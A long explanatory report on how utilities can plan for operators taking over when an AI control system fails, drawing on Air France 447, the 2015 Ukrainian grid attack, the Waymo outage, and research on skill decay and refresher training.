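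On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. Four minutes and 23 seconds later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing everyone aboard. The French air accident investigator, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. One took over and pulled the nose up sharply, to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed, and in less than a minute it could no longer sustain flight. It then stalled, with its wings at too steep an angle to the air to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. Meanwhile, the original fault largely cleared. The last of the three speed displays to recover was wrong for 61 seconds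 at most.

According to the BEA, pilots are meant to stabilise the flight path before diagnosing the problem. The second copilot started diagnosing it while the aircraft was still climbing, and at first he did not notice the climb. He read out fault messages, none of which indicated that the airspeed readings disagreed. Both pilots said they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for that situation. They had never practised it, or manual flying, at high altitude. Control room operators could make the same mistake if they all studied the AI's error log and nobody monitored the tank.

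The accident shows how quickly a licensed crew can lose control after a sudden handover, but it is not evidence of how often AI fails, because the autopilot was not AI. It followed explicit rules and disconnected as designed. An AI that received the same bad readings might have kept flying with them. The accident was also an extreme case. According to the BEA, other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had not used the emergency manoeuvre either, and in the known events their aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths.

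### Failures that announce themselves

When a system announces its failure, the operator doesn't have to detect it. In the Air France cockpit, the autopilot signalled that it had disconnected, and it could not come back on unless the crew pressed a button. But the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot where to steer, vanished and came back several times without any action by the crew. When the bars returned, they were in a different mode, and for part of the time they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The BEA thinks that their return made them more believable, since bars on the display implied valid guidance, and that the pilot probably tried to follow them.

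The stall warning was misleading in another way. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data behind the warning as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

An AI display could easily have the same flaw, so it should show when a model is silent because it has no valid data. An announcement should also name what has failed and what still works, because an operator who sees only "AI unavailable" can't tell whether the pumps are still following the AI's last instruction.

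### Thresholds for leaving the AI

Many AI failures come with no announcement, so the utility needs to decide beforehand what counts as one. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. They leave the values to each owner. For the town's water supply, a first draft might look like this, with invented figures:

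| What the utility watches | Threshold | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Signal that the AI is running | None for 30 seconds | Controller, automatically |
| The AI's commands | Two outside the safe range within an hour | Controller, automatically |
| Two gauges on the tank | Readings differ by more than 20 cm | Controller stops taking the AI's commands; operator finds the bad gauge |
| Demand forecast | Average error above 8% for three days | Operator, at the next shift |

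Written thresholds also spare the operator an awkward judgement. Someone working alone at night may hesitate to switch off an expensive system on a suspicion, particularly if their last three were wrong.

A threshold has to leave enough time for the takeover itself. For a tank that might overflow:

trigger level = upper limit − (fastest rise × takeover time)

The tank in the earlier example has a surface area of 500 square metres, an upper limit of five metres and pumps that deliver 300 cubic metres an hour. If the town used no water, the level would rise by 300 ÷ 500 = 0.6 metres an hour. If someone has to drive to the pumping station to stop the pumps by hand, the takeover might last an hour and a half, and the level could rise by 0.9 metres in that time. The trigger should therefore be at 4.1 metres. An alarm at 4.9 metres would leave only ten minutes before the water reached the limit.

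Very cautious thresholds have a drawback too, because they cause more takeovers, and in each one a person who may be worse at the job than the AI has to do it at short notice.

### A safe state and how long it lasts

Stopping, the obvious fallback when an AI fails, is not safe everywhere. A car stopped in a traffic lane, for example, is safe only if other drivers notice it. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the roads of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100 cars had stopped. Nobody was hurt, and the doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Police blamed a "system failure" while the investigation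 continued, so the fault may have been in the AI, the network or something else.

In most plants, a safe state is temporary. Switching off the pumps prevents an overflow, but the town keeps using water. If the tank stands at four metres, the lower limit is two, each metre of depth holds 500 cubic metres and the town uses 200 cubic metres an hour, the operator has 2 × 500 ÷ 200 = 5 hours before the level is too low. The procedure should give that figure so that the operator knows how much time there is for everything else. An aircraft has no comparable safe state. The closest thing for the Air France crew would have been to hold a suitable pitch and thrust until they understood the problem.

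Holding the AI's last setting is another common choice, and it works if the AI has merely stopped. But if the AI has been making bad decisions for an hour, its last setting may be the worst one available, so the controller should return to a setting that engineers have approved.

### Disconnecting the AI

Suppliers now build AI into some devices, and a utility may have no clear way to switch it off. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise buyers to agree on the conditions for disabling the AI and to keep the operator in control of it. They also recommend an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. Without one, an operator might switch off a demand forecast and discover an hour later that the pump schedule has been using an empty file.

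A switch for taking over from the AI should remove its ability to send commands, hand control to the conventional controller and confirm on the screen that both have happened. It should also work when the network is down. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* advised utilities to assume in their plans that the control system is actively working against safe operation. For an AI that can change settings, this is a reason to install a physical selector at the controller as well as a button on the screen. Someone should operate the switch regularly and time how long the plant takes to settle, because an untested switch may turn out to stop only the display.

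The consultancy Gartner recommends an override that only authorised operators can access, according to Express Computer's *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could trigger shutdown of national infrastructure by 2028*. This is sensible as long as the person on the night shift is authorised to use it.

Disconnecting an AI does not reverse the changes it has already made. Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania, interviewed in ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa*, argues that before an AI changes anything in an industrial network, it should have to present a plan for undoing the change. He sells network services, but adopting his proposal would cost little. Operators would have a list of changes to reverse and would not have to search the logs for them.

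### Rebuilding the picture

Once the plant is stable, the operator has to find out what the plant is doing. The operators Bainbridge described took 15 to 30 minutes to do this before a shift. In a takeover, the operator has as long as the plant can stay in the safe state.

A gradual handover gives the operator more time to understand the situation. The AI might warn that conditions are approaching the limits of its training data, so the operator could start following the readings before anything goes wrong. It might also hand back one pump at a time. If the AI fails suddenly, a conventional controller can hold the process steady while the operator reads the screens, so the operator can still take over gradually. This is probably the most valuable use of conventional automation in a takeover, although the evidence comes more from reasoning and accident reports than from experiments comparing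 gradual and abrupt handovers.

A gradual handover can also confuse people about who controls what. When the Air France autopilot disconnected, the flight controls went into a reduced mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. One pilot read this out, but the BEA thinks the other may not have understood what it meant and may have still held the common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall. An operator who takes back two pumps out of five therefore needs a display that shows, for each pump, whether the AI, the controller or a person is running it.

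Operators need displays that work without the AI. If the control room's main screen shows an AI's summary of 300 sensors, the operator also needs a way to see the raw readings. A page with the last few hours of those readings, the AI's recent changes and any actions it still has scheduled would cover most of what the operator needs to know at first. Scheduled actions are easy to forget, and a valve that closes at three o'clock because of an instruction the AI gave at noon could undo the whole recovery.

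### Ukraine 2015: restoring supply by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers entered the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers, the switches that cut off the current. About 225,000 customers lost power. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American power industry's centre for sharing security information (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, reports that at least 27 substations were disconnected, and probably more. Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, alone reported 30.

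The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They locked operators out of their workstations and wiped many of the computers. They corrupted the devices that carry commands to the substations, so that operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even from a repaired control room. They scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and they flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages.

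The companies disconnected the infected machines and sent out field staff, according to Insurance Journal (2016). At the substations, the staff switched from automatic to manual control and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS. *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* (Behr and Sobczak, 2016) reports that the crews could do this because the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times.

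The Ukrainian crews had a far more forgiving task than the French one, so better preparation may not be the only reason they did better. The breakers stayed open until someone closed them, and the outage, though serious, did not get worse by the second, so a crew could take another half hour if it needed to. Closing a breaker is also ordinary work for field staff, whereas the Air France pilots had to hand-fly an airliner at high altitude, which they had not practised. To judge which case its own takeover resembles, a utility can ask how fast the harm would grow and how often its staff already do the manual task.

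The Ukrainian case shows that a fallback can work when the control room can no longer see or control the grid, provided that equipment and people are in place outside it. It does not show whether operators would notice an AI's mistakes, because the attackers hijacked ordinary control software. SANS warns that running a grid without its control system is risky, and that utilities that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their networks without it. An owner who removes hand controls from a substation because the AI has made them redundant loses the fallback that the Ukrainian companies used to restore power.

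About two months after restoring supply, the companies were still running under constrained operations, according to CISA. Manual operation requires enough people to cover weeks of shifts as well as the first night.

### How far down to go

Running a plant entirely by hand is the last resort. In September 2024, the water plant of Arkansas City, a Kansas town of 12,000 people, switched to fully manual operation after a cyber security incident. Supply continued without disruption, according to Dark Reading's *Kansas Water Plant Pivots to Analog After Cyber Event*. The plant was only six years old, so manual operation does not require old equipment. But Shawn Waldman, who runs a security company, told Dark Reading that manual mode puts a lot of strain on employees. In a case his firm had investigated, the plant only had to isolate the operators' screens and otherwise ran as normal.

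A plant that loses its AI should switch to the conventional controller if that still works, and to manual operation only if it doesn't. The procedure needs to cover both, with setpoints for the controller and the sequence of valves and switches for manual operation. A paper copy is useful because the same failure may affect the server that holds the documents.

The number of staff limits how quickly a utility can switch to manual operation. Suppose a utility has 30 pumping stations and six crews, and each station takes 45 minutes, including the drive. The crews need five rounds, so the last station is under manual control after three hours and 45 minutes. This is acceptable if every tank can go five hours without its pumps. With three crews, the switch would take seven and a half hours, and some tanks would already be too low.

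### When every site needs help at once

A utility may have enough people to take over from one AI but not from all of them at once. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, for example, a power cut affecting up to 130,000 customers knocked out traffic lights across the city, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

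According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation from a remote worker. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at the same time that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. This is the company's own explanation and presents the AI favourably, although public videos did show the stalled cars.

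On this account, the driving software mostly worked, but the arrangement for human help failed. Requesting human help when unsure is a reasonable design for a single car, but it fails when one event makes the whole fleet unsure at once. The same event can also cut the connection to the people meant to help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the outage took down mobile networks as well. A water company that relies on mobile phones to reach its crews has the same weakness, which radios with their own batteries would remove.

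Stopped cars also blocked other stopped cars. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, observed that clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the system treats each one as independent. Utilities can prepare by listing which sites to take over first. A pumping station that serves a hospital probably comes before one that serves a golf course, but utilities should settle less obvious cases before an emergency.

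Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported. Afterwards, Waymo announced a software update that would let the cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should reduce the number of requests for human help, but by giving the AI more authority in the conditions where it used to ask for help. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A utility could similarly count how many of its AI systems one storm could disable, and keep enough staff to take over from that many.

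### Deciding when to reconnect

Operators are usually under pressure to reconnect the AI early, because manual running is tiring and the AI may appear to be working normally again within minutes. The flight director on the Air France aircraft also appeared to be working normally, and the BEA questioned whether it should have reappeared automatically at all. The same doubt applies to an AI that resumes control as soon as its inputs return. A person should decide whether to reconnect the AI, and should know why it failed before doing so. If nobody can find the cause, the utility at least needs a reason to think that the conditions that led to the failure have passed.

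The conditions for returning to the AI should be stricter than those for leaving it. If the utility drops a forecast when its average error exceeds 8% and restores it as soon as the error falls to 7.9%, the utility may switch back and forth all week, with a handover each time. It could instead require a week with the error below 5%, during which the AI runs without control and engineers compare its proposals with what the operators did. If the failure involved an attack or a faulty update, the engineers should first restore the model from a known good copy.

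Reconnecting the AI is also a handover, and someone has to enter into its software what changed while it was disconnected. If a crew has closed a valve by hand at a station without a position sensor, the AI will plan as if the valve were open. A utility with several sites can reconnect one first, in daylight and with a crew still nearby, and leave the rest on conventional control until the first site has run properly for a few days.

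## Which emergency skills fade, and whether supervising keeps them

A takeover plan works only if operators can still do the job after disconnecting the AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC claim that overseeing an AI helps keep people trained for an emergency. Whether it does depends partly on the skill, because people keep some skills for years without practice and lose others within months.

### Five kinds of skill

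Suppose the AI that runs a town's pumps fails during a storm. The operator needs hand-eye control to steady the pressure by adjusting a pump's speed while watching a gauge. She has to recall the procedure for isolating a burst water main, including which valve to close first. She has to keep track of how full the tank is, which pumps are running and what must happen next. If the pressure drops again, she has to diagnose whether another pipe has burst or a gauge is faulty. If she is working with others, she also needs teamwork, such as telling the crew at the pumping station what she has just changed.

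To measure how fast a skill fades, researchers usually train people to a set standard, keep them from practising for a while and test them again. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) summarises a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did this with pilots. After four months without flying, pilots who had learned to scan the instruments and handle the controls well could still do both, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

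Aviation rules reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying by instruments is six months.

### What the larger reviews found

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled results from 53 articles. They measured skill loss as d, which is much like Hedges' g. A negative d means people did worse after a gap than straight after training. Across all gaps, d was −0.75 for physical tasks and −1.15 for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person after a gap would do worse than about 77% of freshly trained people on a physical task and about 87% on a cognitive one.

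Accuracy also faded more than speed (−1.00 against −0.32). *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis limited to skills that involve movement, found a similar pattern. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. An operator who is out of practice may therefore work almost as fast as before but make more mistakes, and a drill that records only her time would miss them.

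These averages are only a rough guide to control rooms. In the 1998 analysis, 88% of the data came from laboratories, and the loss did not grow steadily with time. It was about −1.0 for gaps of up to a week, −0.65 for gaps of one to three months and −1.3 for gaps of more than a year. The last figure is based on three data points. The studies of short and long gaps probably used different tasks. Long gaps are still rare in this research. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the 2025 analysis, reports that nearly half the gaps lasted a week or less.

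Researchers also disagree about whether people forget fixed sequences, such as a start-up checklist, faster than continuous tasks, such as holding a pressure steady. Arthur and colleagues expected fixed sequences to fade faster but found the opposite. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found that fixed sequences fade more. Tatel found no consistent difference and noted that many jobs mix the two. Tatel considers it largely unresolved which tasks fade fastest, except that people retain real-world tasks better than artificial ones.

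*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann et al., 2022), the most relevant review for control rooms, examined 58 studies of complex skills, more than a quarter of them from the process industry. People lost skill fastest at tasks with limited time and many steps in a required order, but they retained facts well. An operator may therefore still know what every valve does but forget the order in which to close them. Experience slowed the loss of skill but did not prevent it.

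Teamwork can fade even when each member's skills don't. In one study in the review, teams lost more skill than their members' individual losses could explain, because the members had become worse at coordinating and at maintaining a shared understanding of the situation. In another, teams whose membership had changed since training did better after the gap in some respects, so keeping the same people together on every shift may not help. But the review found few studies of teams, and they don't show how fast teamwork fades.

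There is also little evidence on how well people retain the skill of keeping track of a situation. Ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone (2022), in *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, retested five military air traffic controllers after two to four months without practice on a complex traffic scenario. They found no clear decline, but five people are too few to rule one out, and most of them had taken extra simulator sessions after the first test.

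### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Unlike someone who has stopped working, the overseer of an AI is at her desk every day, but the machine does much of the job. Airline pilots are in much the same position. Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a simulator of the Boeing 747-400, the aircraft they normally flew. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flight time. A second pilot, who worked for the researchers, carried out tasks on request but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

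To test hand-eye control, the researchers had the pilots fly on autopilot, by hand with the flight director's guidance, and by hand from raw instrument readings. Most of the 16 pilots flew well on raw instruments, though only two still practised it at least sometimes. During the arrival, pilots strayed from 8% of their assigned speeds on autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% on raw instruments, but these differences were not statistically significant.

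Pilots who broke off a landing and climbed away controlled their speed worse with partial automation than with none. They strayed from 38% of their assigned speeds when they had the flight director and automatic thrust, but only 6% on raw instruments. Casner and colleagues suspected that the automatic thrust system, or the pilots' understanding of it, had contributed to speed errors during the arrival. An operator who takes over from an AI while some conventional automation keeps running could have similar trouble.

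Navigation went much worse. In normal service, a computer stores the route and follows it, and none of the pilots still practised navigating by radio beacon. When they had to do so in the simulator, 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it without trouble, so nearly all of them still knew how to use the equipment. But four did not set the final approach course, and seven missed the point at which they should have broken off the landing. Three descended below the permitted minimum, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one pilot made none of these errors.

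The charts gave the correct course and heading. Four pilots even failed to make a descent they had read from the chart and said aloud. Written procedures can make up for poor recall, but they help less when someone has lost their place in them.

To test diagnosis, the researchers introduced three instrument failures after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the problem | Result |
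|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close enough to a stall to trigger the warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not compare the suspect instrument with the correct altimeters and heading indicators elsewhere in the cockpit. All five who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. In the airspeed failure, which resembled the one on Air France 447, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots triggered the warning between four and 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better.

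About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time on autopilot, 11.7% when flying by hand with the flight director and 6.9% when flying by raw instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Mind-wandering was not significantly linked to errors in hand-eye control.

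Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow the automation keep their cognitive skills, while those who let their thoughts drift lose them. The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation between drifting thoughts and navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who are inattentive during a test may also make mistakes without having lost any skill. The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they could not compare the results with the pilots' earlier performance.

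Other studies are less reassuring about hand-eye control. *Flying the Needles* (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand on raw data, and according to its subtitle, automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. Their performance on all five fell below the standard for an American airline licence, yet they believed they were still highly skilled. A utility therefore shouldn't rely on operators' confidence that they could run the plant by hand.

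Taken together, the evidence suggests the following:

| Skill | What happens without practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-eye control | Lasts longest if people learned it well, but becomes less precise | Many experiments; pilot studies disagree about how much people lose |
| Recall of procedures | Fades within months, especially for long sequences in a fixed order | Many experiments, mostly short and in laboratories |
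| Keeping track of the situation | Probably fades quickly when people leave it to a machine | A few small studies |
| Diagnosis | People still notice a problem but often fail to check it or respond well | A few small studies |
| Teamwork | Can fade separately from individual skills, at an unknown rate | Very few studies |

Recall of long procedures has the best claim to fade fastest, and keeping track and diagnosis may be close behind.

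### What supervising exercises

Oversight keeps people trained only if supervising exercises the skills an emergency requires, people supervise actively, and routine cases resemble emergencies. The guidance doesn't examine any of these assumptions.

How much practice an operator gets depends on what the AI leaves her to do. These entries come from reasoning about the tasks and not from experiments:

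| Skill | Runs the plant with AI forecasts | Approves each AI action | Watches the AI run the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-eye control | Yes, if the plant still has manual tasks | No | No |
| Recall of emergency procedures | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Keeping track of the situation | Yes | If she looks beyond the proposal | If she follows the readings |
| Diagnosis | Yes | If she forms her own view | If she investigates problems herself |
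| Teamwork | Yes | Partly | Little |

The evidence for this premise is that even occasional use helps preserve skills. Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly when people had some opportunity to perform the task during the gap, but speed did not. Klostermann and colleagues note that operators in automated plants often use the skills needed to monitor a process and correct deviations. An operator who recalculates the tank level before approving a pump start is practising a skill she will need if the AI fails.

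But in one experiment in their review, people who watched videos of a task during the gap lost as much skill as those who didn't. Watching an AI close valves probably does little to help an operator remember how to close them herself. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that a more capable AI weakens oversight because it takes over the practice that kept the overseer competent. This is an opinion article, and its example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years is hypothetical. The argument is more plausible for an operator who only approves actions than for one who still runs most of the plant.

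### Whether people supervise actively

In the 747 simulator, pilots using the autopilot were thinking about the flight about 80% of the time, so most supervision was at least fairly attentive. The pilots also differed from one another, which suggests that active supervision is possible.

However, the conditions were favourable, because the pilots knew that researchers were watching them and every two minutes someone asked what they were thinking about. Minds may well wander more on an ordinary night shift. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a companion study from the same simulator sessions, in which pilots' minds sometimes wandered during uneventful periods, although the automation was meant to give them time to plan ahead.

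Rules alone don't seem to solve this. Standard airline procedure already requires crews to check the navigation computer's work, for example by making a rough calculation or consulting a chart. Casner and colleagues recommend more active monitoring but question whether people can get better at monitoring a system that seldom fails. The experiments on complacency and automation bias give the same reason for doubt. For supervision to count as practice, a utility needs operators to produce something that shows they did the thinking, such as their own estimate of what the tank level will be in an hour.

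### Whether routine cases resemble emergencies

Routine work prepares people best for emergencies that are larger versions of ordinary problems. An operator who often deals with small leaks has practised much of what she needs for a burst main. Bainbridge made a similar point about plants with frequent alarms, where operators regularly control the process themselves. Routine work also teaches operators what normal readings look like, which they must know to recognise abnormal ones.

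But an AI that works well handles many of those ordinary problems, so the operator sees fewer small leaks. The AI may also fail in conditions unlike any she has handled. Klostermann and colleagues describe a chemical plant that flooded during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. It had flooded before, and the operators prepared for the storm, but none of the experienced staff remembered how severe past floods had been. The operators could not keep flammable material cool enough, and it decomposed and caught fire.

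Researchers distinguish between doing a familiar task after a long gap and adapting to a new situation. In the studies that Klostermann and colleagues reviewed, a good memory helped with familiar tasks but apparently not with new situations. Well-drilled skills did not necessarily carry over to new situations either, but training in how the parts of a system affect one another did help. In the 1998 meta-analysis, the loss was −0.94 when the later test matched the conditions in which people had learned, and −2.07 when it did not. The second figure is based on only four data points, but it suggests that a skill practised on quiet days may be harder to use during a storm.

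The claim that supervising an AI keeps operators trained is therefore too broad. Supervision can help operators keep track of the plant and diagnose problems if they work with the raw readings and regularly make decisions of their own. It offers little practice in manual control once the AI operates the equipment, and almost none in emergency procedures that nobody uses on a normal day, so a utility should not count hours spent overseeing an AI as training in either.

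### Colonoscopy: skill after months of working with AI

Most of the evidence so far comes from conventional automation. The best-known study of AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The AI is advisory and marks suspicious spots on the screen. Advisory AI should be least likely to erode skills in a setting like this, because the doctor still does the whole examination.

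*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in roughly the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations under the new arrangement. All the doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

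| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

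The figures also show how a utility could overestimate the benefit of its AI. If the centres had compared only examinations done after AI was introduced, they would have concluded that it raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. But detection with AI was lower than the doctors' unaided detection before the introduction, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit seen in randomised trials may also come from worse performance without AI. A utility should therefore measure its operators' performance before installing AI, because it cannot recover that baseline later.

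The study has serious weaknesses, many of which the researchers acknowledge. It had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. The patients differed between the two periods, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. Doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The centres that had detected most at first also declined most, which could be partly regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

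Even if AI caused the decline, lack of practice probably doesn't explain it. The doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience and did nearly half of their examinations in the second period without AI. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI. This looks more like complacency that persists after the AI is off than like forgetting. If so, changing how people look at the screen might help more than extra practice.

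A longer study found no such decline in detection without AI after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes the study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved even when working without AI, while weaker ones did not change. The editorial presents this as a challenge to the Polish result, but it wrongly suggests that the Polish decline was concentrated among less experienced doctors.

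Okumura's study has limits too, since it covered one centre and no beginners, and some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI. The two studies also differ on who is at risk. The Polish decline was largest at the centres with the best detection rates, whereas in Okumura's study the doctors who were best at detection improved most. So some people may learn from AI while others become less careful, and nobody has yet shown which conditions lead to which result. Doctors in both studies kept doing some examinations without AI, which is practice that operators don't get in a control room where the AI runs around the clock.

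### Newcomers who never learned without the AI

These findings concern people who once had the skills. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' hand-eye control held up fairly well, but they warn that this result assumes pilots first mastered it, and that less emphasis on manual flying in training could invalidate it. Klostermann and colleagues likewise found that the better people learned a task, the more of it they retained. An operator who learns the job with an AI may have little skill to retain, so a refresher course designed to bring back old knowledge would not suit her.

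*Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (Weinschenk, 2026) describes this risk in data centres, where operators also look after power and cooling systems. With AI, companies can hire people from other industries and quickly train them for specific tasks, while a few experts handle the difficult problems. The newcomers then spend less time with those experts and may never learn how the systems fit together. Weinschenk notes that there is little direct research on skill decay in data centres, so the warning rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

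The problem can stay hidden for years. Suppose a utility has 20 operators who all learned the job before the AI arrived. Each year, two of them leave, and the utility replaces them with people who have only worked with the AI. After five years, half the operators have never run the plant without it. If the utility assigns two operators to each shift at random, about 24% of shifts (10/20 × 9/19) have no one who has run the plant without the AI. A drill in the first year would not have revealed this, nor would a later drill that happened to involve an experienced crew.

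With careful scheduling, a utility can put one experienced operator on every shift until too many of them have left. As they leave, the utility also loses the people who can teach newcomers to run the plant without the AI, so it has to decide early whether newcomers should learn this skill.

### Skills that nobody needs any more

A utility doesn't have to preserve every skill that an AI replaces, because time spent training for an obsolete task is taken from training for a useful one. Most pilots in the 747 study navigated badly by radio beacon, but how much that matters depends on how likely they are to have to do it. If AI makes everyone better at a job and is nearly always available, some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable.

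Recent evidence from colonoscopy gives this argument mixed support. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 examinations in the American veterans' health system, in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. But in a German randomised trial described in ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026), experienced doctors detected adenomas at similar rates with and without AI. Where AI adds little, there is little to offset a loss of unaided skill. Both studies measured how much AI helps while it is in use, not how it affects people's skills.

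Which skills control room operators need to keep depends on what they can fall back on when the AI fails. If yesterday's demand figure is good enough for a day or two when the forecast fails, operators no longer need to be expert forecasters. If a conventional controller can hold the tank level, they may not need to adjust pumps by hand, provided that the controller does not depend on the same network or sensors as the AI. But someone on duty has to know how to isolate a burst main by hand if a crew would have to do it within an hour.

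An operator may also need a skill to judge the AI's work, even if she would never use that skill to run the plant. Someone who can't make a rough forecast herself will find it harder to tell when the AI's forecast is absurd. Checking a forecast may take much less skill than producing one, so a utility could let operators' detailed forecasting skills fade and keep them practiced at the rough calculation. It should be more reluctant to let diagnosis skills fade, because operators need them both to catch the AI's errors and to run the plant without the AI.

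## Planning refresher training and practice without the AI

The utility has to schedule practice for skills that operators would need only if the AI failed. It can plan this in five steps: list the tasks needed to run without the AI, rank them, choose a way to practise each one, set an interval, and test operators before each refresher to see how much skill they have lost.

### Listing and ranking the tasks

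The list should come from the takeover procedure, because those are the tasks operators will actually face. For the town's water supply it might look like this, with illustrative ratings:

| Task without the AI | Harm if it goes wrong | Likely loss without practice | Second try possible? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a burst main by hand | High | Fast, because the valves have a fixed order | No | 1 |
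| Work out which of two gauges is wrong | High | Probably fast | Sometimes | 2 |
| Direct field crews by radio | High | Unknown | Sometimes | 3 |
| Run the pumps by hand | Medium | Slow for the controls, faster for the sequence | Usually | 4 |
| Switch to the conventional controller | Medium | Slow, because it takes only three steps | Usually | 5 |
| Estimate tomorrow's demand | Low | Slow | Yes | No refresher |

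Annette Kluge (2016), in *Cognitive Readiness*, suggests choosing training cases by their difficulty, importance and frequency. Kluge is a psychologist at Ruhr University Bochum, and her group has run many of the experiments on refresher training for process plants. Tasks that are difficult, important and rare have the highest priority, because operators largely stay in practice on frequent tasks through their normal work.

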